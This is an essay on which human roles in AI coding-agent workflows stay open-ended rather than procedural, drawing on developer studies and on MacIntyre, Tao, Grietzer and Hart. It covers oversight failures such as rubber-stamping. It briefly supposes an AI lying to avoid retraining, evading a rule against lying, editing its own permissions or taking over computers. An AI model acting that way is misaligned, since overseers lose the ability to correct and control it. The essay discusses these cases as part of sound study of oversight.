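# Which human roles in automated workflows remain open-ended rather than procedural

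## What makes a role open-ended or procedural

An *automated workflow* is a sequence of work steps, most done by software and the rest by people. A person's role is *procedural* if someone can fully specify correct performance before the work begins and a person unfamiliar with the work can then check it, as with counting the cash in a till at closing time. A role is *open-ended* if the work includes deciding what counts as good performance, and doing the work can change that standard. For example, an editor who judges whether a manuscript is ready for print has an open-ended role, because no one can fully specify beforehand what "ready" means for that manuscript.

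The difference matters because laws and company policies often call for human involvement without specifying the kind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how policymakers, developers and the firms that use AI have come to agree on human oversight as a remedy for several risks, but adds that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

### Six roles in one pipeline

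Suppose a clinic's patients keep missing appointments, and its software team gives the problem to an *AI coding agent*, a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and rewriting code. Someone sets the aim of texting patients the day before their appointments. The agent drafts a plan, and someone approves it. As it works, the agent pauses before certain commands, such as one that alters the database, and someone allows or refuses them. Someone reviews the finished code change. Someone handles the exceptions the agent finds, such as patients who have asked the clinic never to text them. Finally, someone decides whether to release the new version to patients. One person may hold all six roles, or they may be divided among as many as six people.

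In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw their workflows. The developers planned, watched or waited, reviewed, sent corrections, sometimes fixed the code by hand, and sometimes wrote down lessons for the next task. The errors a person can catch depend on their position in the workflow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command.

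Three tests sort the roles:

1. Can anyone state success before the work starts? A *specification* is such a statement, made in advance, of what a task must achieve and how people will test for success.
2. Could an outsider apply the standard and reach the same verdicts as an insider?
3. Does doing the work change the standard?

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that grading language model outputs changed participants' grading criteria, an effect the paper calls *criteria drift*. Participants had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were, so thinking harder at the start would not have been enough to settle the criteria they needed for grading.

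A person can change a verdict without changing their standard, though. One participant gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift among domain experts and lay users, but does not establish how far they were just reacting to the particular outputs they saw. The third test should therefore count only changes that a person would still defend after seeing other examples.

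Applied to the clinic, the tests give these results:

| Role | Success stated in advance? | Outsider can apply the standard? | Work changes the standard? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the aim | No | No | Yes | Open-ended |
| Approving the plan | In part | In part | Often | Mostly open-ended |
| Approving each command | Yes, with written rules | Yes, with written rules | No | Procedural |
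| Reviewing the finished change | In part | Only the automated tests | Yes | Open-ended, with a procedural part |
| Handling exceptions | Only for familiar ones | Only for familiar ones | Yes | Open-ended until a rule covers the case |
| Deciding on release | For a checklist, yes | For a checklist, yes | If the decision weighs risks | Either |

Stating the aim is open-ended because there is no earlier document to check it against, though everyone checks the later steps against the aim. If a clinic's team decides to reduce missed appointments by sending text messages, a stranger can confirm that the team has written down an aim, but not that text messages are the right solution. The patients who miss appointments may have no way of getting to the clinic. The aim also changes once there is something to look at. A developer in Park and colleagues' study explained that a plan cannot hold all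 of a person's intent, that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that people discover the guesses only at review.

Approving the agent's plan is partly procedural. The reviewer checks that the plan covers each requirement and leaves alone the files the agent must not touch. Deciding whether the approach suits this particular system is more open-ended and takes someone who knows the system. In the study by Park and colleagues, developers repeatedly revised the plan with the agent's help until they were satisfied.

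*Approving each command.* *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with a written approval policy. By default, agents may edit files inside the user's project directories. They need a person's approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, and to submit any computing job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The policy fixes when a person must answer. The role becomes fully procedural once the team also writes down what the answer should be, such as yes to software packages on an approved list and no to any deletion of patient records. A newcomer could then do it on the first day. The platform's team arrived at two refinements of its policy only by running the system, so writing the policy was an open-ended role even if applying it is not.

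METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much of the standard that reviewers apply to a finished change is captured by a specification, in this case automated tests. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 changes made by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. Even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions, roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests would not have gone into the project. Some did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

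Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that this can happen with tests that accompany a change, because their writers meant only to validate that change, not to define a standard for any solution.

To check for inconsistency, METR also had the maintainers review human changes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of them, so even insiders do not all apply one fixed standard. The artificial setting may explain some of this, since the issues were old and the projects' usual automated checks were missing. METR sees some subjectivity in the last stretch before acceptance, and warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. It does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, because each agent had only one attempt and no feedback.

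Handling exceptions is procedural when the team's handbook covers the case and open-ended when the case is new. For example, a clinic's team may have to decide whether to telephone patients who refuse texts, write to them, or leave them alone. Once the team has decided, it can put the answer into a file that the agent reads before each task, as some of Park and colleagues' developers did with their own lessons. Later cases of the same kind are then procedural, and only cases nobody has met before remain open-ended.

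Deciding on release is procedural if the clinic's rule is that the tests pass, a second person has reviewed the code and a backup exists, because anyone can apply that rule. The decision is open-ended if, once those checks are met, the manager must still weigh the risk of wrong messages against another month of missed appointments, with two people on the front desk to take the calls.

### One title, two kinds of role

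A job description such as "reviews the agent's work" hides these differences. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. That may be carelessness or a defensible way to use limited attention. Either way, these developers review code and approve actions under the same title, but do the two jobs differently. Similarly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

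The design of a system can also change a role from one kind to the other without changing its title. In *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2025) recalls proofreading her academic work as an act of care, the last chance to improve a text before publication. Her publisher's new online system instead led her through a series of queries about fields and reference formats, many of them apparently generated by AI. She connects this with a psychological theory from the 1980s that interruptions push people towards narrower descriptions of their own actions, from "give the text a last polish" down to "replace a word". This is one person's experience, and Herzog says she found no replications of the theory. The example doesn't depend on the theory, though, because a publisher that wants only answers to queries has made proofreading procedural, even if the author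 wants to do more.

### Difficulty, worth and automation

Whether a task is open-ended does not depend on how difficult it is. Choosing the wording of the clinic's text message is easy but open-ended, whereas adding up ten thousand figures by hand is wholly procedural, even though it is hard to do without error. Reviewing code can be open-ended even when the changes are small. The accepted human changes in METR's sample altered about 17 lines of code on average, and maintainers still disagreed with earlier decisions to accept them.

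A procedural role can be the most valuable one in a pipeline if the error it prevents is serious enough. On the *PegasusAI Studio* platform, for example, an agent that wrote to its own configuration file without a prompt could change its own permissions. Preventing this doesn't require fine judgement, only a person or system that reliably applies the rule.

Machines can still do open-ended work. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, first studied the writings of four early users of coding agents from 2025, then surveyed a wider group in August and September 2026. The four had kept for humans the tasks of judging which information matters for a task and splitting work into pieces that a human can review, but among the survey's 171 agent users, humans and agents shared both. Reviewing a change for gaps and risks was wholly or mainly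 the human's task for 36% and wholly or mainly the agent's for another 36%. A changing standard doesn't in itself rule out machines either. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a way of training language models in which the grading criteria change during training as new weaknesses appear, though whether the new criteria are good is a separate question.

### Three questions that run together

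People arguing about human roles often confuse three questions. The first is whether the work is open-ended, which can be judged by applying the tests above to the work alone. The second is whether only a human can do it, which depends on what machines can do and on whether some decisions need a human for reasons other than skill. The third is whether the person in the role is actually doing it, which depends on that person and their workload.

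Whether a role is open-ended, whether an agent could fill it and whether a person actually performs it are separate questions, and an answer to one is poor evidence for another. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 86% of agent users assigned the final judgement that a change is ready to ship wholly or mainly to the human. But the survey asked who *should* make that judgement, so the figure shows what developers want rather than what agents could manage. It is even weaker evidence that the person who signs off has reviewed the change. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person has a formal place in the process but lacks the time, expertise or authority to affect it. The clinic's release decision could be open-ended and within a good agent's ability, yet nobody may really be making it if the manager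 just clicks "approve" between meetings.

### What "human in the loop" means

*Human in the loop* is the usual phrase for human involvement in an automated system, and people use it loosely. Mitchell and colleagues define it as an approach in which people actively participate in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace it to aviation, where the human's role was to prevent harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where it was to authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where it was to supply responses for training.

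That definition covers nearly everyone at the clinic. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a stricter one. A human is *in* the loop if the process can produce no output without that person's contribution, as when the agent waits for a yes before it alters the clinic's database. A human is *on* the loop if the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it, as when the agent goes ahead after a minute unless somebody objects. Some writers add a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

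None of these positions settles whether the role is open-ended, since approving a command and deciding on release are both gates. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes, but they hold that an overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. *Substantive oversight* comes from a person who understands the case, forms a judgement on it and has the power to change the outcome. A gatekeeper can also provide this, and Baum and Laux would say that such a person holds two roles. They warn, however, that someone who runs a process can lose the distance needed to oversee it.

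*Rubber-stamping* is approving output without forming a judgement on it. Someone who compares a command with the approved list is not rubber-stamping, because they have judged the command, even if by another person's standard. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It can affect a slow and conscientious reader. For example, a reviewer at the clinic might notice that one patient would receive the same message twice, but let it pass because the agent's summary lists no problems. This reviewer formed a judgement and then deferred to the machine, which a time log would not reveal, though it might reveal rubber-stamping.

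Five views differ on what makes work open-ended and why a person should hold a role at all. Alasdair MacIntyre finds open-ended work in practices, which are cooperative activities whose participants set and extend their own standards of excellence. A tradition going back to Aristotle holds that no set of rules covers every case, so someone must judge what the particular case calls for. A third, more economic view is that people will remain where it is expensive to tell good work from bad. Defenders of procedure reply that human discretion is often inconsistent, and that review works better when its steps are fixed. On the fifth view, some decisions need a person who can be held accountable for them, even if a machine would have decided just as well.

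## Practices that set their own standards

Nobody could write a full specification for some activities, because people discover what good work is by doing them. MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, calls these activities practices. His account suggests why a checklist might capture all of one person's work but miss most of another's, although he was not writing about software.

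### What counts as a practice

MacIntyre defines a practice as a coherent, complex, cooperative and socially established activity. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, presumably because it is too simple. Because a practice is cooperative and socially established, newcomers learn from people who already do it and from the work of their predecessors. A practice has *internal goods*, which people can gain only by taking part in it or in something very like it. They gain these goods by trying to meet standards of excellence that partly define the activity. Over time, their efforts extend both what people can do and what they think the activity is for.

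That final requirement makes a practice open-ended. MacIntyre's fullest example is portrait painting. Medieval painters of saints made icons, and nobody asked whether a painted St Peter looked like the man himself. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters aimed at likeness instead. On MacIntyre's reading, Rembrandt then painted naturalistic faces that were also icons, of a kind no one had previously conceived. However carefully a medieval patron had listed what a good painting of a face should achieve, the list would have left out what Rembrandt did.

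MacIntyre distinguishes practices, such as football, farming and architecture, from the skills that serve them, such as throwing a football well, planting turnips and bricklaying. Every practice needs technical skills, but people can perfect a skill without ever reconsidering its purpose. Painters and physicists do reconsider the purpose of their work, so he holds that a practice never has a goal fixed for all time.

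To explain internal goods, he imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and the same again for winning. As long as sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. Later, with luck, the child comes to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and from then on only the child would lose by cheating.

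Sweets, money and status are *external goods*, which people can always get in some other way. Usually, the more one person has, the less there is for others. Competition also produces internal goods, but these benefit everyone in the practice, as when Turner transformed seascape painting. A reviewer whose only reward is a fee for each approval is like the child playing for sweets, and has no reason to read what they approve except the risk of being caught if they don't.

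Chess, physics and medicine are practices, while chess clubs, laboratories and hospitals are institutions. Institutions raise money and hand out pay, power and status, and MacIntyre thinks they must, because no practice survives for long without an institution. But this dependence also means that an institution can corrupt the practice it houses. *Practice, Reason, and the Good* (Bernacchio and Sinnicks, 2025) cites an argument that this happened to banking, which was a practice with its own virtues until institutional targets and market competition drew bankers away from them. The online system at Herzog's publisher may have had a similar effect on proofreading.

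### Fixed rules and open standards

The rules of chess are fixed. Anyone with a rule book can check that each move was legal and that the game ended in checkmate, even if they play badly themselves. But neither the rules nor the result is enough to judge how well someone played. A player may win a dull game because the opponent blundered, or lose a brilliant one, and players' ideas of brilliance have changed as they studied one another's games.

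Chess programs are now better than any grandmaster at measuring how much a move helps a player win, so an outsider with a laptop can check that part of good play too. But the programs rate moves only by that standard, and the child who has come to love chess wants more from a game than winning.

Detailed rules are not evidence that the work they govern is procedural. The same is true in software, where METR's maintainers rejected changes that had passed every automated test.

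MacIntyre holds that people with no experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods, which would seem to disqualify most managers and many reviewers. But he allows that a competent judge of painting may be either a painter or someone willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach. By that standard, someone reviewing an agent's code doesn't have to write code as well as the agent does, but must have learned from people who know what good code is.

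### Learning what an activity is for

MacIntyre describes standards that change over generations, and the philosopher Talbot Brewer describes a similar change within one person. His book *The Retrieval of Ethics*, which Tamar Schapiro reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines a *dialectical activity* as one whose value people cannot fully grasp at the start but come to see more clearly by taking part. A student may begin philosophy with only a vague sense that it is worthwhile. The student learns a little about what a good argument would be from the first clumsy attempts, then makes a better attempt and learns a little more. Brewer finds the same pattern in friendship, conversation and art. His model is the longing for God in early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, in which people never fully understand the God they long for.

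Brewer contrasts this with what he calls the world-making conception of agency, on which an action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about. A specification fits that conception because it describes a state of affairs and a way to test for it. If Brewer is right, a beginner who writes a specification for a dialectical activity is describing an aim they do not yet understand. The criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* may be a small-scale example.

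Schapiro doubts that Brewer can do without ordinary aims. Someone who loves philosophy may want to write a paper on a certain topic. That desire has a definite object, and writing the paper fulfils it. Love of an ideal normally produces limited goals like this, which people can meet or fail to meet. Her point seems right, and it helps explain how open-ended and procedural work fit together. A journal editor's concern for good scholarship is never completed, but it leads to tasks that can be, such as getting the corrected proofs back by Friday. Software can take over many of these tasks while the editor still decides which ones are worth setting.

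### What makes mathematics good

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, people judge work by more than its validity. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, lists 21 qualities that people may mean when they call mathematics good, including rigour, technique, taste, clear exposition, beauty and depth. He sees no obvious way to rank them all, and warns that a field can decline by pursuing one or two at the expense of the rest. Its members might produce many astonishing conjectures that nobody can prove, or keep finding shorter proofs of classical results without discovering anything new.

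The qualities that matter most depend on the state of the field. A new field may need bold guesses and experiments, while a mature one may need a general theory, so mathematicians have to keep debating which qualities matter most as their work changes the field. Tao nevertheless suspects that a single standard underlies the list, because good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds.

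Tao's case study is a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s. It shows that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length. Szemerédi's proof was very hard to follow, but a tool he made for it, a way of approximating huge networks by simple ones, proved useful in several other subjects. Mathematicians then found three quite different proofs of the theorem, each of which opened up new questions. Tao and Ben Green drew on several of these ideas to prove that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. Even a paper retracted because of an unrelated error supplied one ingredient of their proof.

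Peli Grietzer (2026), in *After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, turns Tao's account into a general theory of practices, with an acknowledged debt to MacIntyre. Grietzer extracts five conditions that mathematical excellence must meet, without claiming that they are enough to define it:

- A. Excellence belongs to particular pieces of mathematical activity.
- B. A piece of work is excellent partly because it builds on excellent work from the past.
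- C. It is excellent partly because it reliably tends to bring about future excellent work that builds on it.
- D. Excellence usually comes with qualities that are easier to assess one at a time, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems.
- E. In a given field at a given moment, some of those qualities go with excellence more closely than others.

Conditions B and C sound circular because they explain excellence partly by pointing to other excellence. Grietzer compares this to saying that a healthy tiger is one whose body tends, among other things, to keep it healthy, which is true and informative but not a full definition. However, a fad also leads to more of itself. Condition D helps distinguish excellence from fads, because a fad need not bring strong theorems with it, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, and Grietzer accepts that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves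 too.

According to Grietzer, people who care about a practice "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and an honest person promotes honesty honestly. Scientists who cared only about spreading true beliefs might use bribery or propaganda whenever that worked better than publishing research. Science works as a shared enterprise because scientists mostly submit their work and let other scientists' judgement decide how far it spreads. As a result, no single person's theory of where science should go controls the outcome.

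This is sensible only if good work leads to more good work, a requirement Grietzer calls the *material efficacy condition*. Among the mathematical actions open to someone, the most excellent ones must also be roughly the best at increasing the total of excellent mathematics in future. The comparison excludes non-mathematical actions, such as robbing a bank to fund a research institute, even though they might increase the total further. It also assumes ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire offered to give mathematics 100 billion dollars once the mathematician Jacob Lurie had done some long division by hand, that dull calculation would do more for future mathematics than any other piece of mathematics.

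### Counting theorems

The choice of standard can reverse a judgement of someone's career. The geometer William Thurston described two episodes from his own career in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). As a young man he worked on foliations, a branch of geometry, and proved several dramatic theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field. They advised one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

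He then turned to three-dimensional spaces and changed his approach. He sent notes on his way of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, gave many talks, and was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove. Others found their own proofs of one of his main results, and some of those proofs led to further mathematics. When he wrote the essay, the field was thriving.

A committee that counted theorems per year would prefer Thurston's work on foliations, while one that asked what his work had made possible would prefer his later work, and conditions B and C support that choice. The evidence is Thurston's memory of his own career, and the two fields may have differed in ways he overlooked. He considers whether people left foliations because it had run out of interesting questions, but rejects this because the few who stayed kept finding them. He instead blames papers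 that outsiders could not follow and the shortage of credit left for anyone else.

That second cause complicates the distinction between internal and external goods. Thurston thought the emphasis on credit for theorems slowed mathematics down, yet his work on three-dimensional spaces succeeded partly because he left credit for others to earn. He held that mathematicians produce human understanding. Brewer (2011), in *Talbot Brewer Responds*, likewise took understanding to be the aim of theoretical thinking, because propositional knowledge can be trivial even in large quantities.

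In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want from solving problems if AI tools can do much of the solving. His first answer is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. That would reward false proofs, so he adds that someone must verify them. A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so he adds that it should be communicated clearly, and then that other mathematicians should digest and accept the result. In the fifth version, the result must also find its place in the definitive theory of the subject, the form in which students learn it. After decades in mathematics, Tao needed five attempts to specify one of its goals, and he put a question mark after the fifth.

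Tao also gives a reason to worry about Grietzer's condition. He argues that progress toward one goal of mathematics used to bring progress toward the others. Solving a hard problem usually led to new techniques, new students and eventually textbooks, so people could aim at one goal and trust that the rest would follow. AI tools could change this by producing correct proofs much faster than anyone can absorb them. A proof that nobody can build on would not count as excellent under condition C, so this does not refute Grietzer. But excellent work needs readers before it can lead to more excellent work, and readers with too many proofs to get through may never reach it. The condition could then fail for mathematics as a whole, even if mathematicians kept their standards.

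### Writing a draft and judging one

People might want to keep the open-ended part of a practice for themselves if that part is what gives the practice its value. One proposal, built on MacIntyre's definition, distinguishes between determinate and indeterminate standards of excellence. A *determinate* standard, such as correct spelling or citation format, can be met in only one way. An *indeterminate* standard, such as the force of an argument or the beauty of a melody, can be met in countless ways. Under this proposal, AI that handles determinate standards is a tool, while AI that handles indeterminate ones substitutes for the person and takes away their chance to reason about what to do.

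The proposal comes with a thought experiment, the *Hidden-Output Test*, in which a person can no longer see their work once they finish it. An interviewer who can see it asks them how they tried to meet each indeterminate standard and where that shows in the result. Someone who wrote an essay could explain why the weakest objection comes first, while someone who pasted the question into a chatbot could offer only generalities. The test is a rough guide because people forget many of their choices, though they tend to remember the important ones.

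The proposal applies only to first drafts. On this view, a person who edits an AI's draft, even heavily, is not the author of its choices in the full sense, because the AI has already worked out one way to meet the indeterminate standards and the editor is responding to it. This view has some merit, since an editor who starts from a finished argument may never notice the arguments it displaced, and misses the experience of building one from scratch.

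A contribution can be just as open-ended when it responds to earlier work. An appeal judge starts from another court's decision and the lawyers' written arguments, and may still give reasons that change how later courts decide. A referee for a mathematics journal has to decide whether someone else's proof matters, which is often harder than deciding whether it is correct. The mathematicians who looked for new proofs of Szemerédi's theorem were responding to a result that had already been proved, and under Grietzer's condition B all excellent mathematics responds to something.

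The proposal therefore seems right about authorship of the draft, but wrong if it implies that judging a draft is a lesser kind of work. A referee doesn't write the paper but is fully the author of the report on it, and the Hidden-Output Test works just as well on that report. For example, one could hide the code change that the clinic's reviewer has just approved and ask what they looked for, what worried them and why they let it through. Only a reviewer who judged the change, rather than just clicking "approve", can answer, even if the code is excellent.

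Tao proposes a similar test for publication. He thinks nobody should publish a result if its authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Authors who let an AI find the proof and then spent a month mastering it would fail the Hidden-Output Test but could pass Tao's. Tao's test looks more useful for oversight, because an overseer needs to understand the work but need not have produced it.

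### Whether oversight can be a practice

Refereeing in mathematics comes close to meeting MacIntyre's definition of a practice, at least as part of the larger practice of mathematics. Referees are usually mathematicians, they learn the job from editors and colleagues, and their decisions help shape what the field values. Tao regards editors and referees as essential to the profession because they turn one person's achievement into shared understanding, though they get little credit. He expects AI tools to help filter submissions but does not believe that human referees can be removed. This is a judgement about how a community comes to accept a result, and he offers no evidence that machines would referee badly.

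Oversight might also be a practice itself. Bernacchio and Sinnicks list scholars who have argued that accounting, human resource management and even management in general are practices, and MacIntyre thinks that making and sustaining institutions has all the features of one. Grietzer also describes *support practices*, which serve another practice without being part of it. Couples therapy, for example, is separate from the couple's relationship and has its own standards, but a therapist can't do it well without understanding what the relationship is for. A safety reviewer who works with software teams but does not write their software might also be engaged in a support practice.

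The person at the clinic who approves commands one at a time is not part of such a practice. They work alone, never learn which approvals were mistakes, and have no colleagues to argue with about hard cases, so nothing they do could extend anyone's idea of good oversight. A more impressive title would not change this, but letting several reviewers compare their decisions and revise their standards together might, if the cases varied enough for them to disagree. The team would then have at least the beginnings of a practice, although any member could still stop paying attention.

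### Bricklaying and other doubtful cases

MacIntyre does not explain why bricklaying fails to be a practice, and says that the exact range of practices is not of first importance at that stage of his argument. A bricklayer could fairly object that repairing an old wall takes judgement about which bricks to save and how to match a bond that nobody uses any more, and that bricklayers have long learned such things from one another. Sinnicks argues in a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of work that contemporary working life can be more MacIntyrean than MacIntyre realised. But if management and banking count as practices alongside chess and physics, the term may no longer distinguish anything.

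Bernacchio and Sinnicks suggest looking at how the work changes the people who do it. In a practice in good order, participants get better at imagining alternatives, stepping back from what they want, and giving reasons that others can assess. They also cite business ethics writer Ron Beadle's advice to look for a history of conflict and innovation through which standards emerged. Both criteria apply to a particular way of organising work, so two people in the same trade can differ in whether they belong to a practice. A bricklayer who restores old walls with a team that argues about how to do it may well belong to one, while a bricklayer who follows a drawing at a set number of bricks per hour has only a skill.

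This makes the boundary between open-ended and procedural roles less arbitrary but also less stable, because an employer can move a job across it. For example, if a firm lets an agent choose the design and leaves a developer to confirm that the tests pass, the developer's job has become procedural.

### Practices that do harm

An activity's own standards may ignore everyone outside it. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) criticizes Tao's 21 qualities of good mathematics on this ground, arguing that mathematicians mostly judge mathematics from within the field, without considering its effects on society. It proposes that good mathematics must have at least one of the mathematical virtues and none of a list of ethical faults. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes teaching students that the pursuit of beauty can itself lead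 mathematicians to produce harmful work.

MacIntyre's account of internal goods is not enough to answer this. Bernacchio and Sinnicks concede that nobody can justify a practice by its internal goods alone to critics who think other things matter more. An old-school banker could explain the virtues of traditional banking to other bankers, but not to an economist who thinks efficiency and growth would do people more good. In his later work, MacIntyre looked for an answer in human nature. On this view, practices matter because they help people flourish as human beings, and being a good thief does not make someone a good human being. Bernacchio and Sinnicks add that practitioners have a duty to listen to outsiders, including those who want the practice shunned altogether.

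That limits the authority of experts in an automated workflow. A patient whose phone buzzes at three in the morning can tell that something is wrong with the clinic's new code, even if only an experienced developer can tell whether it is well made. An overseer who belongs to the practice protects its standards, but someone else has to speak for the people it affects.

### Whether practices are only for humans

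The word "human" appears three times in MacIntyre's definition, but the definition gives no reason to exclude other participants. Grietzer wants AI agents to take part, or at least to reason as participants do. An AI that maximised its own future honesty might lie today to stop anyone retraining it to be less honest, and one that followed a rule against lying might look for ways around it. Grietzer hopes for an agent that treats honesty as a practice and promotes it only by honest means.

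Grietzer gives a first sketch of how such an agent would choose. It adds two scores for each possible action *a*:

value(*a*) = honesty of *a* + expected future honesty if the agent does *a*

Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit on future honesty is lower. Suppose the honesty of the action is scored from 0 to 10 and future honesty from 0 to 2. A lie that scores 3 for honesty can total at most 5, however many years of honest work it would secure. An honest answer that scores 9 totals at least 9, so the agent never tells that lie. It might still prefer a slightly less candid answer that scores 8 if that raised the future honesty score by more than 1.

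Grietzer sees difficulties. An AI devoted to mathematics might not know whether taking over the Earth's computers counts as doing mathematics, the way picking up a pen does. An AI therapist devoted to one couple on Mars might harm everyone else for their sake. Grietzer answers that such agents would also need general virtues, such as kindness and respect, that govern how they pursue everything else. Whether training can produce these virtues is an empirical question, and the essay reports no experiment. If training can produce them, MacIntyre's kind of open-endedness gives no reason to reserve a role for a person.

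Some practices may still need people because of what they are for. If Thurston is right that mathematicians produce human understanding, a machine can supply a proof and even explain it well, but it cannot understand the proof for them. Tao similarly argues that correct homework does not achieve the goal of training a mathematician. Bernacchio and Sinnicks argue more broadly that people develop their ability to reason about what is good largely by taking part in practices. These are reasons for people to keep doing mathematics, banking or carpentry, but they don't show that whoever approves an agent's work has to be human, unless someone learns or understands something by doing the approving.

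## Judgement where rules run out

MacIntyre finds open-ended work in practices such as painting and physics. On an older view, more ordinary work can be open-ended too, because a person must recognise that a case falls under a rule before applying it, and further rules cannot fully settle whether it does.

Suppose the clinic decides that its software must never text a patient who has opted out. One patient ticked a box two years ago to refuse marketing messages. The team has to decide whether that counts as opting out, and adds a second rule that refusing marketing does not mean refusing reminders. The next patient replied to a text about a prescription with "please stop messaging me", so someone must decide whether a prescription text is a reminder.

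### Why a rule cannot apply itself

The clinic's trouble is a small example of a regress that philosophers have described in several ways:

1. To act on a rule, a person must recognise that the present case falls under it.
2. Suppose they can recognise this only by consulting another rule, about when the original one applies.
3. That rule is general too, so they need another to apply it, and another to apply that, without end.
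4. A person who needed all these rules could never act on any of them.
5. People do act on rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another.

Step 5 requires the ability that Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called judgement. He held that people can practise it but can't teach it as a set of rules. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, for lack of natural judgement or of enough practice on real cases. Examples help, and Kant compared them to the frame that supports a child learning to walk.

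The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that acting intelligently does not mean thinking of a rule and then obeying it. The computer scientist Peter Naur restates the argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). People can obey a rule cleverly or stupidly, so if cleverness came from rules, they would need rules for obeying rules, and so on in an infinite regress. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts. For example, someone can tell jokes well without being able to state what makes a joke funny.

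In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil gets as far as 1,000 correctly, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier numbers are consistent with this, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The teacher could explain further, but the pupil could misread the explanation too. Wittgenstein thought there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what people do. People with the same training go on in the same way, and following a rule is a custom they share.

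The regress shows that something must respond to cases without consulting a further rule, but that need not be a person, and the work need not be open-ended. The regress applies even to counting the cash in a till, since a cashier has to recognise a coin as a coin, yet that role is procedural because nearly everyone recognises coins the same way. A pocket calculator also ends the regress, because its circuits add numbers without looking up a rule about adding. Work becomes open-ended only where there is no usual response or the usual response is wrong.

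### No vehicles in the park

Aristotle described such cases in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general rule is right every time. He blamed this on the variety of human affairs, not on the lawmaker. The remedy is *equity*, which means deciding the case as the lawmaker would have decided it if present. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. Equity requires *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. People get it from experience of particular cases, which is why Aristotle thought the young could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom.

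In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* over Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In the penumbra, he argued, logic alone cannot give the answer, and whoever applies the rule has to consider what it ought to achieve.

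A park keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles can turn away a delivery van without thinking. When a child arrives in a battery-powered toy car, the keeper can let it in if the council wanted a quiet park where people can walk safely, because the toy is slow and makes little noise. A racing cyclist is just as quiet but might hit a toddler, and the keeper has to weigh the walkers' safety against the cyclist's pleasure because the council never did.

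Hart later pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled. Deciding an unforeseen case makes the aim more definite. The keeper's decision about the cyclist therefore meets the test that doing the work changes the standard. Criteria drift in grading works in much the same way.

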